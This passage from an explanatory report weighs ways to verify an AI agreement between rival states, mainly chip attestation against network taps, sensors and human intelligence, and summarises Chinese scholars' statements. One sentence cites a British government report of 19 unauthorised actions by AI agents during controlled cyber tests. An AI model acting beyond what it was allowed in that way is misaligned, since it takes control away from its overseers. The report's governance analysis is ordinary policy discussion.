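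Cankaya, who works at the same institute, would largely abandon the search for processors that two rivals can both trust and put the effort into taps, separate computers and reruns. That plan doesn't remove every shared dependency. In a LessWrong exchange headed *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a reader objected that it still needs chip tracking that both sides trust, because a government and its companies could otherwise build data centres without the verifier knowing. The reply accepted this but described it as outside the plan's scope and more a political problem than a technical one.

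Baker and colleagues avoid choosing one approach by proposing six layers of verification, each of which could in principle do the whole job:

- security features inside the AI chips
- network taps
- analog sensors, such as power meters
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Attestation belongs to the chip-based layer, the only one of the six that relies on the accelerators' own security features. If each layer had an even chance of missing a violation, and the layers failed independently, all six would miss it once in 64 times. If China ignored the chips' reports, the other five would miss it once in 32. If China began with a 10 per cent suspicion of a violation and the checks found none, its suspicion would fall to 0.35 per cent without the chips' reports, compared with 0.17 per cent with them. Real layers would be less independent than this, since the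 same guards might protect both the taps and the sensors. Baker and colleagues also expect that states could get around both the chip-based layer and the external devices until research has made much more progress. They think the layers that rely on people could start sooner, but are unsure how well they would work.

For an agreement in the next few years, Cankaya's priorities make more sense for a government in China's position, because spending money on better attestation would not resolve its main doubt. Attestation would still have some value, since many chips already support it and a cheating State A would have to forge reports as well as fool the taps. Replacing insecure chips, however, would be expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million data-centre GPUs, roughly the number Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion.

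### What Chinese authors have said

Chinese scholars have supported verification in general terms. Harack and colleagues cite a 2024 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety as evidence that researchers see a particular need for verification. Contributors included Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, alongside Western scientists. Dong (2026), of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, opens *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* with a British government report of 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents during controlled cyber tests, to illustrate how hard it is to control increasingly capable systems.

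Chinese authors have published little in English on whether a rival's signed chip reports should count as treaty evidence. The Chinese government's 2025 complaint about the H20 chip concerned what an American maker might do to a Chinese buyer. Forged reports about an American data centre would be a different threat, and Beijing has not said publicly what evidence about such a site it would accept.
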